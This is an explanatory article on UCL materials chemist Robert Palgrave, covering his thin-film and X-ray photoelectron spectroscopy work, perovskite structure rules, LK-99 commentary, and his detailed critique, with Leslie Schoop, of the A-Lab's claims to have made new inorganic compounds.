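# Robert Palgrave: materials chemist at University College London and critic of AI discovery claims

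## Training, university posts and teaching

Robert Palgrave is Professor of Inorganic and Materials Chemistry at University College London (UCL) and director of HarwellXPS, the UK's national facility for X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (XPS). XPS identifies the elements at a surface, and their chemical state, from the energies of the electrons that X-rays knock out of it. Palgrave works in solid-state chemistry, making inorganic solids, determining how their atoms are arranged, and relating that arrangement to how the solids behave in devices such as solar cells and batteries. Outside chemistry, he is best known for publicly disputing a *Nature* paper in November 2023. He challenged its claim that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that mixes, heats and analyses inorganic powders under AI control, had made dozens of new materials.

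Palgrave doubted that the powders the A-Lab made were new compounds. By then he had spent about twenty years growing solids under controlled conditions and measuring them.

### Growing thin films

Palgrave took a first-class degree at UCL in 2003 and stayed on for a PhD with Ivan Parkin, whose laboratory makes coatings for glass and solid-state gas sensors. He finished the PhD in 2007, on the chemical vapour deposition of gold nanoparticle thin films, according to Research Complex at Harwell's *Professor Robert Palgrave*. In chemical vapour deposition, a gas or fine mist carries the ingredients over a hot surface, where they react and leave a solid layer. Gold particles tens of nanometres across absorb visible light, and the colour they absorb depends on their size, shape and surroundings, so a film whose particles vary widely in size has poorly defined optical properties. Palgrave and Parkin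 narrowed the range of sizes by adding a surfactant, whose molecules attach to the particles' surfaces.

Palgrave then held two postdoctoral posts, working on a different way of making films in each. At Oxford he worked on molecular beam epitaxy, in which ingredients evaporate in an ultra-high vacuum and beams of their atoms or molecules condense on a single crystal. The film grows slowly enough to continue the crystal pattern underneath, which is what "epitaxy" means. He also worked there on photoemission spectroscopy, the family of techniques that includes XPS. At Liverpool he worked on pulsed laser deposition, in which short laser pulses blast material off a solid target and the plume settles on a surface opposite. This method suits oxides of several metals because the film can have roughly the same composition as the target.

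UCL appointed him Lecturer in 2012 and promoted him to Reader in 2017 and Professor in 2019. *Dr. Robert Palgrave*, an entry in the third-party directory ScholarLink, also lists him as head of UCL's Inorganic Chemistry section. The directory is weak evidence on its own, and Research Complex at Harwell does not mention this post.

Palgrave's postdoctoral training shaped his first work as a lecturer. A profile from those years, preserved on X-MOL, a Chinese site for researchers, describes a group that used epitaxial films to study photocatalysts, materials that use light to drive chemical reactions. The stated aim was to produce "structurally simple samples, from which strong conclusions can be drawn" about how structure governs function. A powdered photocatalyst contains many grains with different orientations and often more than one crystal structure, and any of these differences could explain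 why one batch works better than another. A film with one structure and one orientation rules out most of these explanations, but such films are slow to make and unlike anything in commercial use.

The Palgrave Research Group has since moved well beyond films, and now lists new absorbers for solar cells, thermoelectric materials (which turn heat into electricity), ionic liquids and "cation ordering in complex oxides" among its subjects. A cation is a positively charged ion, usually a metal in these solids. The question of which cation occupies which position in a crystal was later central to Palgrave's dispute with the A-Lab team.

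### How X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy works

XPS uses the photoelectric effect, in which light ejects electrons from matter. The operator places a sample in a vacuum and aims X-rays of a single known energy at it. Many instruments, including one at the University of Nottingham, use X-rays from aluminium, with each photon carrying 1486.6 electronvolts (eV). An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it is accelerated through one volt.

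When an atom absorbs such a photon, the whole of the photon's energy goes to one electron. Some of it goes into freeing the electron from its atom. This is the binding energy, which differs from one element to the next and from one electron shell to the next within an atom. A much smaller amount, the work function, goes into the step from the solid into the vacuum. The electron carries off what is left as energy of motion:

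kinetic energy = photon energy − binding energy − work function

Take gold, the subject of Palgrave's doctorate. Electrons in one of its inner shells, the 4f shell, have a binding energy of about 84 eV. The work function in the equation is that of the spectrometer, since sample and spectrometer are in electrical contact and share a common reference level, and operators find it by calibration. Suppose that it is 4.6 eV. The electrons then leave with

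1486.6 − 84.0 − 4.6 = 1398.0 eV

In the laboratory, researchers do the calculation in reverse, working out the binding energy from the measured kinetic energy. The electrons pass between two metal hemispheres at different voltages, which bend their paths so that only those of a chosen energy reach the detector. The instrument steps through the energies and counts the electrons at each one. A peak at 1398.0 eV means a binding energy of 84.0 eV, which suggests gold. Gold's 4f level is a close pair, with the other member nearly 4 eV deeper, so the spectrum has two neighbouring peaks, and the spacing between them is a useful check.

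The area of a peak depends on the amount of the element, but some elements emit electrons far more readily than others under the same X-rays, so the analyst divides each area by a sensitivity factor for that element before comparing them. If one element has a peak area of 600 and a factor of 3, and another has an area of 200 and a factor of 1, the surface holds equal numbers of the two atoms. In good conditions, the strongest peaks give a composition to within 5 or 10 per cent of the true value, and weak peaks are much less accurate. Laboratory instruments cannot detect hydrogen or helium.

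XPS also shows an element's chemical state. The University of Nottingham gives the example of iron, which occurs in compounds as Fe²⁺ or Fe³⁺ depending on whether each atom has lost two electrons or three. An atom that has lost more electrons holds the remaining ones more tightly, so their binding energy is higher, they come out more slowly, and the peak shifts. The shifts are often only an electronvolt or two, but they are reproducible. The binding energy of carbon's electrons similarly rises from hydrocarbons through alcohols and esters to carbonates, as oxygen atoms draw charge away from the carbon.

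All of this information comes from a very thin layer at the surface. X-rays go deep into a solid, but an electron on its way out soon collides with something, loses energy and no longer contributes to the peak. The chance of escaping without a collision falls exponentially with depth. If the typical distance between collisions is 3 nanometres, about 63 per cent of the signal comes from the top 3 nanometres and 95 per cent from the top 9. This agrees with the 5 to 10 nanometres that the University of Nottingham quotes for the method.

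X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (XPS) analyses only the surface of a sample. This is an advantage for studying coatings and catalysts, which work through their surfaces, but a serious limit for ceramic powders. A grain may be a thousand nanometres across or more, and its surface may have reacted with the air. The core-level peaks also don't directly show how the atoms repeat in space. Chemists use powder X-ray diffraction for that, which identifies crystalline solids from the angles and intensities at which a powder scatters X-rays, and samples the grains much more deeply. The A-Lab team identified its products by diffraction, and the later argument was about diffraction patterns. Palgrave's experience of making and analysing crystalline solids is therefore more relevant to that argument than his standing in XPS, which is not in itself a reason to side with him.

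### HarwellXPS

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public funder of British science, pays for the national facility. In September 2017, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Investigating composition and structure at the surface of materials* (2017) announced it as new and advertised a training day that October at Harwell, in Oxfordshire. The facility was meant to give university and company scientists access to first-rate instruments and people who knew how to run them. According to Research Complex at Harwell's *HarwellXPS*, the service has partner hubs at Cardiff University, UCL and the University of Manchester, each offering specialist analysis.

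Much of the equipment is designed to overcome the limits of ordinary XPS. Operators can strip a sample layer by layer with an ion beam and take a spectrum at each depth. They can also tilt the sample to collect electrons that leave at a shallow angle, which come from nearer the surface. Higher-energy X-rays produce faster electrons, which can escape from deeper in the sample. Near-ambient-pressure instruments keep some gas around the sample, so that users can study a catalyst under conditions closer to those it works in than a vacuum.

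When the facility applied for another five years of funding, its team reported that more than 300 papers had used its data in its first six years, according to Aberystwyth University's *HarwellXPS*. That count gives an idea of how heavily the facility was used, but little indication of the papers' quality. The facility has also been expanding into energy research. UKRI's *HarwellXPS Development* describes an equipment grant led by Cardiff and lists batteries and capacitors among the areas where users needed more than the facility could offer. Palgrave's own group took on a research fellow in 2021 to study sodium-ion batteries by XPS while they operate.

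His title at the facility appears to have changed. The Research Complex at Harwell listed him as Co-Director in a profile that was online by April 2024, and by 2025 he was using the title Director. The distinction matters because UKRI, EPSRC's umbrella body, required an academic as nominated director in its call for a team to run the national facility, with ultimate responsibility for carrying out the grant. The team had to understand the needs of the country's XPS users, manage the facility's daily operation and have the confidence of the field.

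A chemist in a post of this kind works with many samples made by other people. The Palgrave Research Group says it applies photoemission to problems "ranging from space science to medical devices", and his publication list at X-MOL reflects this range. In 2015 and 2016 alone, he co-authored papers on conducting polymers, scaffolds for growing tissue and semiconductors containing scandium, as well as on his own photocatalysts. In such collaborations, the spectroscopist often has to tell a colleague what is on a sample's surface, whether or not it is what the colleague intended.

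### Teaching and outreach

Palgrave taught as a doctoral student, when he held a university demonstratorship in the chemistry department. He is now a Senior Fellow of the Higher Education Academy, a professional recognition for experienced university teachers that normally requires evidence that they teach well and have influenced how their colleagues teach. He is also a Fellow of the Royal Society of Chemistry.

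Much of his teaching happens in the laboratory. His group has taken undergraduates for their final-year projects, students from UCL's master's course in Materials for Energy and Environment, and doctoral students, some with industrial backing. ThermoFisher, which makes XPS instruments, sponsored an engineering doctorate on carbon nitride between 2014 and 2019, and Edwards Vacuum co-sponsored a later one on ionic liquids. Several students combined experiment with calculation, some under joint supervision with the computational chemist David Scanlon. Palgrave had therefore been training students to work with both before the dispute over the A-Lab, which took its targets from a database of computed crystal structures.

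Outside the university, his work has been with school pupils. His Research Complex at Harwell profile lists him as chair of the chemistry department's outreach committee, and by 2025 he described himself as a member. He has worked with the Institute for Research in Schools, a charity that gives pupils the chance to do their own scientific research; the Tutorfair Foundation, which provides tutoring for children whose families could not afford it; and Generating Genius, which helps young Black people into science and engineering degrees.

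### LK-99

A few months before the A-Lab paper, Palgrave commented publicly on a claim that did not involve AI. In July 2023 a team in South Korea led by Lee Sukbae and Kim Ji-Hoon posted preprints reporting that LK-99, a grey-black solid, was a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. A superconductor carries current without resistance, and every accepted example needs either very low temperatures or very high pressure. The preprints set off a rush of attempts to repeat the work, many of which people followed live on social media. In his threads that summer, Palgrave examined the claim through the synthesis and the diffraction data.

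There was plenty to find there. LK-99 is a lead phosphate in which copper replaces about one lead atom in ten. The team made it by heating lead sulfate oxide with copper phosphide, and the equation they gave for the reaction did not balance: there were atoms on one side with no counterpart on the other. One way to balance it is

5 Pb₂(SO₄)O + 6 Cu₃P → Pb₉Cu(PO₄)₆O + 5 Cu₂S + Pb + 7 Cu

By this calculation, the reaction produces five units of copper sulfide for every unit of LK-99, along with elemental lead and copper. The Korean team's own diffraction pattern contained copper sulfide peaks, and a group trying to repeat the work found them too. Copper sulfide changes its crystal structure a little above 100 °C, and its electrical resistance drops steeply as it cools through that point. The Korean team had reported a sharp drop at nearly the same temperature, so the impurity could account for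 the signal they had attributed to superconductivity.

Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, and her colleagues reached a related conclusion from their own samples. Physics World reported in August 2023 that they first tried to identify what LK-99 was, leaving aside whether it was a superconductor. X-ray diffraction on their best crystal revealed at least three components. Schoop said the recipe "does not result in a single-phase material". A phase is one distinct crystalline solid in a sample, which may contain several. Within months she and Palgrave were working together on the phases in the A-Lab's powders.

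## Research on the structure of solids

Much of Palgrave's own research is about which inorganic compounds can exist and how their atoms are arranged. In a 2020 paper, his group studied both questions for metal halides with the general formula A₂BX₆, where X is a halogen (fluorine, chlorine, bromine or iodine) and A and B are cations, with A the larger. Some of these compounds absorb visible light, contain no lead, and survive air and moisture better than the lead iodides in experimental solar cells. Chemists would therefore like to know which other compounds in this family they could make.

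### Double perovskites with missing cations

The A₂BX₆ structure derives from perovskite, ABX₃. In a perovskite, six X ions surround each B cation in an octahedron, the octahedra share corners to form a framework, and the A cations sit in the cavities. Removing every second B cation in a regular pattern gives A₂BX₆. Chemists call this a vacancy-ordered double perovskite because the empty positions form a pattern and the repeating unit is twice as long as in the original perovskite.

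In *Geometric Analysis and Formability of the Cubic A2BX6 Vacancy-Ordered Double Perovskite Structure* (2020), Rahim, Cheng and colleagues treated every ion as a hard sphere of fixed radius. They derived four limiting models, each constraining the distances between ions in a different way. Each model predicts a lattice parameter, the edge length of the crystal's repeating unit cell. The team compared these predictions with measurements in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a large but incomplete catalogue of reported structures.

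In the best model for the fluorides, the A and X ions just touch, which leaves the octahedra well apart. With heavier halogens, the lattice parameter is a compromise between a cavity of the right size for A and suitable distances between X ions. In many of these compounds the X ions of neighbouring octahedra overlap considerably. The July 2020 preprint called chemists' common description of the octahedra as isolated "misleading", but the published abstract omits this remark.

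The team used the models to set criteria for which combinations of ions should form the structure. They also used the hard-sphere model to predict a compound whose A cation would rattle in its cavity. A calculation using density functional theory, a standard quantum-mechanical method for finding the properties of solids, gave the same result.

Palgrave is listed last of the seven authors, a position chemists usually give to the project's leader. Two months before the preprint, another group, Fedorovskiy, Drigo and Nazeeruddin (2020), had analysed 170 known A₂BX₆ compounds and concluded that the tolerance factor, an older rule for perovskites, also worked for these compounds. They thought it could help with up to 796 new inorganic compounds.

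Palgrave's group has also made compounds of this type. In *Phase transitions and optical properties of the trigonal perovskite (CH3NH3)2TeCl6*, Liu, Cockcroft and colleagues (2022) grew crystals of a tellurium chloride with an organic A cation, methylammonium. They then compared the size of the A cation with that of its cavity across related compounds. Compounds with ratios between 0.89 and 1.17 were mostly cubic, although several compounds with small cations did not fit this pattern. Palgrave also worked with Bhatt, Stucky de Quay and colleagues (2025) on *Exploring the radiation damage of vacancy-ordered double perovskites*, which reported a new tin bromide of the family, characterised by X-ray diffraction and XPS.

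### The tolerance factor

The tolerance factor dates from 1926 and the geochemist Victor Goldschmidt. Picture a cube with B cations at the corners, X ions halfway along the edges and an A cation in the middle. If B and X touch, the edge of the cube is 2(rB + rX), where r is the radius of each ion. The distance from the centre of the cube to the middle of an edge is the edge length divided by √2, so A touches X only if rA + rX equals √2(rB + rX). The tolerance factor is the ratio of these two lengths:

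t = (rA + rX) / (√2 (rB + rX))

In strontium titanate, SrTiO₃, strontium is A, titanium is B and oxygen is X. Their usual radii are 1.44, 0.605 and 1.35 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a tenth of a nanometre), so

t = (1.44 + 1.35) / (1.414 × (0.605 + 1.35)) = 2.79 / 2.765 = 1.01

A value of 1 means that A fits its cavity exactly, and strontium titanate is indeed an undistorted cubic perovskite at room temperature. The excess of 0.01 is within the uncertainty of the radii; many tables give oxygen a radius of 1.40 Å, which brings t to 1.00. As a rule of thumb, perovskites form when t is between 0.8 and 1. A is too small for the cavity below that range and generally too large above it.

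The rule sorts about 85 per cent of oxides correctly. In *On the application of the tolerance factor to inorganic and hybrid halide*, however, Travis, Glover and colleagues (2016) found that it was useless for iodides, the compounds that mattered most for solar cells. They collected 32 inorganic ABX₃ iodides. All had tolerance factors between 0.8 and 1, but only eight were perovskites. Palgrave was again the last author, and also the corresponding author.

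The team traced part of the problem to the standard tables of radii, which are based on oxides and fluorides. Bonds to iodine are more covalent, meaning that the atoms share electrons more, and are often shorter than expected from the standard radii. The team used 579 halide structures to work out new cation radii that depend on the halogen. For example, the radius of lead in iodides is 1.03 Å, down from 1.19 Å in the standard tables.

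Two lead iodides show the effect. The team classed caesium lead iodide as a perovskite and rubidium lead iodide as a non-perovskite. The old radii give tolerance factors of 0.85 and 0.82 respectively, both within the range for perovskites. The new radii give 0.89 and 0.86, on either side of the team's boundary of 0.875.

A second condition is that the B cation must be large enough to keep six X ions from overlapping, which requires rB/rX to be at least 0.41. For iodides, this means a B radius of at least 0.90 Å, which rules out many metals. Together, the two conditions correctly classified 31 of the 32 iodides and 147 of 159 halides overall.

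These scores slightly overstate how well the method works, because the team chose the 0.875 boundary after seeing where the known iodides fell. The 0.41 limit is better evidence because it follows from the packing of spheres, and the iodides divided at that value with corrected radii.

The paper by Travis and colleagues also listed 14 unreported iodides with organic A cations that ought to be stable. The team tried to make three of them, but the products reacted so readily with moisture that the team could not determine their structures. The team concluded that there "may be little opportunity" to discover entirely new and effective solar absorbers of this simple type. SciVal, a citation service, counts 1,079 citations of the paper.

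In 2016, Palgrave published work on predicting which compounds exist, a question that drew wide attention in 2023 with GNoME, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting stable crystals. His methods were far narrower than GNoME's. They were rules of thumb for a few families of halides, and anyone could apply them with a table of radii.

### One formula, two structures

Palgrave's most cited paper is about titanium dioxide (TiO₂), the most widely used oxide photocatalyst. It occurs as rutile and anatase, crystals with the same composition but different arrangements of atoms. In *Band alignment of rutile and anatase TiO2*, Scanlon, Dunnill and colleagues (2013) set out to explain why a mixture of the two often works better than either alone.

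Light lifts an electron from a filled range of energies, the valence band, across a gap into an empty one, the conduction band. The electron leaves behind a hole, which behaves like a positive charge. If the electron and hole soon recombine, the energy is wasted. In a mixture, they can end up in different crystals, depending on how the bands line up. An influential measurement from 1996 had put anatase's conduction band above rutile's, which would send electrons into the rutile.

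Scanlon and colleagues tested this with several kinds of calculation and, independently, with XPS. In pure samples, the distance from an inner titanium level to the top of the valence band differed by 0.05 eV between the two crystals. In particles containing both, the inner level lay 0.44 eV deeper in anatase. The top of anatase's valence band therefore lies 0.44 − 0.05 = 0.39 eV below rutile's. Anatase's band gap is 0.17 eV wider, so its conduction band is 0.22 eV lower than rutile's. Electrons should therefore flow into the anatase, contrary to the accepted picture, and holes into the rutile.

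According to the paper, Palgrave was one of the four authors who designed and carried out the sample growth and the XPS; others did the calculations. Maheu, Cardenas and colleagues (2022), in *UPS and UV spectroscopies combined to position energy levels of TiO2 anatase*, later measured an offset of 0.4 ± 0.2 eV on commercial powders, using ultraviolet light instead of X-rays. Their result supports the direction of the offset better than its exact size. They measured the two crystals separately and cautioned that contact between them might shift the levels. The paper by Scanlon and colleagues has 2,105 citations in SciVal.

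The group's work on other subjects also combines measurement with calculation. Exaly's publication list, *Robert G Palgrave* (2024), includes a 2021 paper on a barium bismuth oxide as a promising thermoelectric. It also includes several papers on ionic liquids, which are salts that are liquid at or near room temperature. One of these, from 2018, tests calculated atomic charges against experiment.

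### How chemists identify a powder

Rutile and anatase contain the same elements in the same proportions, so chemical analysis cannot tell them apart. Powder X-ray diffraction can. The atoms in a crystal lie in stacks of evenly spaced planes, and X-rays reflected from successive planes reinforce one another only at certain angles. For a wavelength λ and a spacing d, the condition is

λ = 2d sin θ

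The detector sits at an angle 2θ to the incoming beam. Common salt has planes 2.82 Å apart, and X-rays from a copper source have a wavelength of 1.54 Å. This gives sin θ = 0.273 and a peak at 2θ = 31.7°.

A diffraction pattern is a plot of intensity against this angle. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the unit cell, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms in it. Very small crystals broaden the peaks, and Maheu and colleagues used the peak widths to estimate crystallite sizes of about 7 nanometres in their anatase and 25 in their rutile. The grains of a powder point in every direction, so reflections that a single crystal would send to different places are plotted along a single axis, and many overlap.

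Rietveld refinement extracts as much as possible from this crowded line. The analyst proposes a structure for each phase thought to be present, and a program calculates the pattern that the mixture should give. It then adjusts the lattice parameters, atomic positions, peak shapes and amounts of each phase to make

Σ w (observed − calculated)²

as small as possible. The sum covers every point in the pattern, and w gives more weight to the more precise points. Analysts usually report the remaining mismatch as a percentage, Rwp. Liu and colleagues obtained 9.19 per cent for their tellurium chloride, starting from a structure they had already determined on a single crystal. Their model accounted for every observed peak, which was their evidence that the powder was pure.

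A low Rwp does not prove that the structure is right. The program refines only the structures it is given, so it cannot detect that a compound left off the list would fit better. Adding adjustable parameters nearly always improves the fit, whether or not they correspond to anything in the sample. Different structures can also give the same pattern. For example, Liu and colleagues could not tell from their single-crystal or neutron data whether the methylammonium ions lay exactly on an axis of the crystal or were scattered just off it, so they used the model with fewer parameters.

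In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), Palgrave and Schoop's group at Princeton later made the general argument that anyone claiming a new material must show why it explains the data better than known ones do. When two structures fit about equally well, they would choose the more symmetrical one, because it has fewer quantities to adjust. Measuring the elements present helps less than one might expect, because in a mixture the result is an average over all the phases.

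### Order, disorder and solid solutions

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same crystal structure, with cations and chloride ions alternating in all three directions. Chemists can combine them in any proportion, as Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where x runs from 0 to 1, although the two salts tend to separate if the crystal cools slowly. The combined crystal is a solid solution, meaning its composition can vary continuously between those of two or more compounds. Its sodium and potassium ions are distributed at random over one set of positions, which is called compositional disorder. Crystallographers describe this disorder by giving each cation position a fractional occupancy, such as half sodium and half potassium. The fractions are averages over the crystal, since each real position holds either a sodium or a potassium ion.

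The diffraction pattern of the solid solution looks much like that of either salt, with the peaks moved. Vegard's law says that the lattice parameter changes in proportion to composition:

a(x) = (1 − x) a(NaCl) + x a(KCl)

Sodium chloride has a lattice parameter of 5.64 Å and potassium chloride has one of 6.29 Å, so by Vegard's law a solid solution of the two in equal parts should have one of 5.97 Å. Its diffraction peak should appear at 29.9°, between the corresponding peaks of sodium chloride at 31.7° and potassium chloride at 28.4°. A powder of separate grains of the two salts would show both original peaks instead. The law is usually a good approximation, and chemists also use it to estimate composition from a measured lattice parameter.

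In an ordered structure, each element occupies its own set of positions. If sodium and potassium occupied alternate layers of the crystal, for example, the structure would repeat only every second layer, and a new diffraction peak would appear near 15°. In the disordered crystal, neighbouring layers are the same on average, so the X-rays they scatter cancel at that angle. Ordering makes the layers differ, so the cancellation is incomplete. Depending on the structure, ordering may add peaks or change the heights of existing ones.

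The extra peaks can be faint. When Liu and colleagues cooled their tellurium chloride below about 200 K, its octahedra twisted and its unit cell grew, but the powder pattern gained only a few weak peaks. For ordered cations, the strength of the new peaks depends on how differently the two elements scatter X-rays. Electrons scatter the X-rays, so the difference between Na⁺, with 10 electrons, and K⁺, with 18, is easy to detect. Sn⁴⁺ and Sb⁵⁺ both have 46 electrons, so if tin and antimony occupied alternate positions, the order would be barely detectable with X-rays and a chemist would need another technique to confirm it.

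Disorder is hard to simulate for a different reason. Diffraction averages over an enormous number of local arrangements, whereas a simulation normally has to specify which atom is where. Peng and Zhong (2026), in *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials*, describe how rapidly the number of arrangements to calculate grows. A block of sodium-potassium chloride only two unit cells along each edge has 32 cation positions, and there are 601,080,390 ways to fill half of them with sodium and half with potassium. About 400,000 remain after discarding those that symmetry makes equivalent, and each needs its own quantum-mechanical calculation. Researchers can sample a few arrangements or replace the mixture with an imaginary average atom, but these shortcuts may lose real atoms' preferences for particular neighbours.

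The omission matters at high temperatures because the number of possible arrangements gives a disordered crystal an entropic advantage that grows with temperature. For an equal, fully random mixture, the advantage is kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or 0.076 eV at 1,000 °C. An ordered structure with the lowest calculated energy at absolute zero can still be less stable than the disordered version at that temperature, unless its energy is lower by more than this amount. The Materials Project, the computed database that supplied the A-Lab's targets, contains no compositionally disordered compounds, according to Leeman and colleagues.

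## His objections to the A-Lab's claims

### What the A-Lab team reported

Computers can propose stable crystals far faster than chemists can make them, and the A-Lab team wanted to close that gap. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) started from 58 compounds that the Materials Project listed as theoretical, meaning the ICSD had no entry for them. They checked the calculated stabilities against data from Google DeepMind. Every target was either more stable than any combination of competing phases or within 0.01 eV per atom of being so. The team knew of no earlier synthesis for 52 of the 58.

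For each target, a machine-learning model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar compounds, and another model chose the temperature. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces, ground the products and measured their diffraction patterns. Other models identified the phases in each pattern. Automated Rietveld refinement then checked the identification and estimated how much of each phase was present. The team counted a synthesis as a success if the target made up more than half of the product. If every recipe fell short, another algorithm proposed new ones using the results so far and calculated reaction energies.

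This last step worked well for the calcium iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉. Some recipes formed two intermediate phosphates that released only 0.008 eV per atom when they reacted to form the target, so there was little energy to drive the reaction. The algorithm found a route through a different intermediate that released 0.077 eV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70 per cent.

In 17 days the A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and the team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 targets, a success rate of 71 per cent. Team members then reground and reheated some of the failed samples by hand and obtained two more, which raised the rate to 74 per cent. The paper also gives a figure of 78 per cent (43 of 55), which excludes three targets whose calculated energies the team had come to distrust. Szymanski and colleagues traced 11 of the original 17 failures to slow reactions and others to errors in the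 calculations.

### The exchange in late 2023

*Nature* published the paper online on 29 November 2023. The next day, Palgrave posted a thread on X pointing to what he called "very serious problems" with it, according to Chemistry World (2024). He argued that the automated analysis had misidentified some of the products and that chemists had already made others. He told VentureBeat that some of the calculated patterns were "utterly, completely different" from the data. He also wrote to *Nature* to dispute the paper's central claim.

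Gerbrand Ceder, who co-led the A-Lab project, replied on LinkedIn within days. He presented further data, including evidence that the products contained the right elements, and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that "a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" but wrote that the team aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, not what the best or even the average human could do.

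Palgrave replied on 2 December, citing the A-Lab's lead-antimony compounds. The ordered structures the team was aiming for have the same formulas as the disordered ones already in the literature, so evidence about composition cannot show which the lab made. Composition is also weak evidence that any unpurified powder is the intended compound, because a failed mixture contains the same elements in the same overall proportions as the starting ingredients, unless something evaporates.

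Leslie Schoop, the Princeton chemist who had examined LK-99 that summer, contacted Palgrave after his first thread and offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. Their groups posted it as a preprint on 8 January. *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. *PRX Energy* published the final version, with the same conclusion, on 7 March.

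### What a claim of newness requires

Leeman and colleagues begin with what "new" means for an inorganic solid. Chemists may reasonably disagree about whether a solid solution with 10 per cent potassium is a different material from one with 20 per cent, so anyone claiming a new material should explain how it differs from the known ones. The A-Lab team counted a material as new if it was absent from the ICSD. The critics thought this a poor criterion because the ICSD omits many known compounds, especially disordered ones, but they mostly judged the A-Lab by it anyway.

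Many of the targets turned out to be known disordered compounds with their cations rearranged into a regular pattern. Evidence for such a target has to show that its cations are ordered, because that is the only difference between it and the known compound.

The critics also argue that a chemist must rule out known phases before inferring an unknown one. Suppose a chemist heats ingredients containing the elements X, Y and Z, hoping to make XYZ. The furnace may instead produce XY, XZ and YZ, or another compound such as XY₂Z₄, and some of the ingredients may not react. If a mixture of these explains the diffraction pattern, the chemist has no need to suppose that XYZ is present. Checking only for signs of XYZ can easily give a false positive, because related structures share many of their peaks.

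They also require a measurement of composition as well as structure, as several learned societies do for newly reported materials. The measurement should come from a nearly pure sample. By that standard, they consider the A-Lab's threshold of 50 per cent purity "anomalous".

### Four kinds of error

The A-Lab team classified 36 compounds as successes, including the two made with human help, and seven as partial successes, in which the target was less than half of the product by weight. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 successes. Many compounds had more than one error, so the counts for each error add up to more than 36.

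| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly | 18 |
| The structure file used in the fit differs from the predicted structure | 8 |
| There is no evidence for the predicted cation order | 24 |
| The compound was already in the literature | 3 |

One very poor fit was for barium zirconium tin oxide, Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where the A-Lab's model left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with four known phases, two of which were unreacted ingredients. They estimated that only 21 per cent of the powder by weight was a compound with the intended composition, and that compound was a known disordered perovskite.

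Missing cation order was the most common error, affecting two-thirds of the claimed successes. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not part of either team, described a similar problem to Chemistry World. She said that many of the A-Lab's products had identical diffraction patterns because they were substituted variants of the same compound, and that the AI mistook each change in composition for a new compound.

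### Mg₃NiO₄

The magnesium nickel oxide Mg₃NiO₄ was one of the two compounds the A-Lab team obtained only after regrinding the powder by hand. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the structure of common salt. The Materials Project predicted an ordered combination of the two, with nickel in a quarter of the cation positions. Along each axis of the unit cell, layers with equal numbers of magnesium and nickel ions alternate with layers whose cations are all magnesium.

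This pattern repeats every 4.20 Å. With X-rays from a copper source, the ordered crystal should therefore give a peak where

sin θ = λ / 2d = 1.54 / (2 × 4.20) = 0.183

which puts it at 2θ = 21.1°. A disordered crystal gives no peak at this angle. Ni²⁺ has 26 electrons and Mg²⁺ has 10, so the peak from an ordered crystal should be easy to see. The A-Lab's pattern does not have one.

The structure file the A-Lab team supplied for this compound also had magnesium and nickel mixed at random, although the team claimed the ordered structure. The team had disclosed that where it suspected disorder was causing a poor fit, it refined the data with a disordered version of the target. Leeman and colleagues objected that this changed the prediction to match the result, and that in most such cases the disordered version was already known.

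They then used the cell length to work out which disordered crystal the A-Lab had made. Vegard's law applies between 4.1718 Å for pure nickel oxide and 4.214 Å for pure magnesium oxide. The A-Lab's file gives 4.20311 Å, so the magnesium fraction is

x = (4.20311 − 4.1718) / (4.214 − 4.1718) = 0.0313 / 0.0422 = 0.74

About 74 per cent of the cations are magnesium, very close to the 75 per cent in the formula Mg₃NiO₄. The agreement is a little lucky, since an error of only 0.001 Å in the measured length would change this figure by more than two percentage points.

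The cell length shows that the ingredients combined in roughly the intended proportions, and the missing peak shows that the cations were not ordered as predicted. The product was therefore a solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide. Chemists can make these solutions at any composition and have studied them for years as catalytic materials. Leeman and colleagues added that a different synthesis might still produce the ordered compound.

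### The lead-antimony compounds and Naples Yellow

The A-Lab team reported five oxides of lead and antimony, each also containing one of iron, indium, hafnium, tin or zirconium. All five belong to the pyrochlore family, A₂B₂O₇, though the lead members usually have less oxygen than this formula implies. Lead occupies the A positions, and in the predicted structures antimony and the additional metal each have their own B positions. Leeman and colleagues found that chemists had described disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986, with the two metals sharing the B positions at random.

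Diffraction is much less decisive here than for Mg₃NiO₄. The calculated patterns of the ordered and disordered tin compounds are almost identical because tin and antimony ions scatter X-rays similarly. The critics could fit the A-Lab's data with the known disordered compound and some tin dioxide. The cell lengths in the A-Lab's files are also close to those of the known compounds. The largest discrepancy, for the tin compound, is about half a per cent (10.617 Å against 10.565 Å).

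The critics list hafnium among the metals that X-rays can barely distinguish from antimony. This looks like a mistake, since Hf⁴⁺ has 68 electrons and Sb⁵⁺ has 46. The A-Lab's hafnium data might be worth examining more closely.

These compounds are related to Naples Yellow, a pigment based on lead antimony oxide. The ancient Egyptians used versions of it, and later makers lost and rediscovered it several times, up to and after the Renaissance. Leeman and colleagues count the A-Lab as the most recent rediscoverer.

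### How far the evidence goes

The 24 compounds without evidence of cation order vary in how strongly they count against the A-Lab. For Mg₃NiO₄ and Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the data contradict the prediction. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, ordering should raise a peak near 18.4° from 33 to 59 per cent of the height of the strongest peak. The A-Lab's ordered model made this peak much too tall to match the data.

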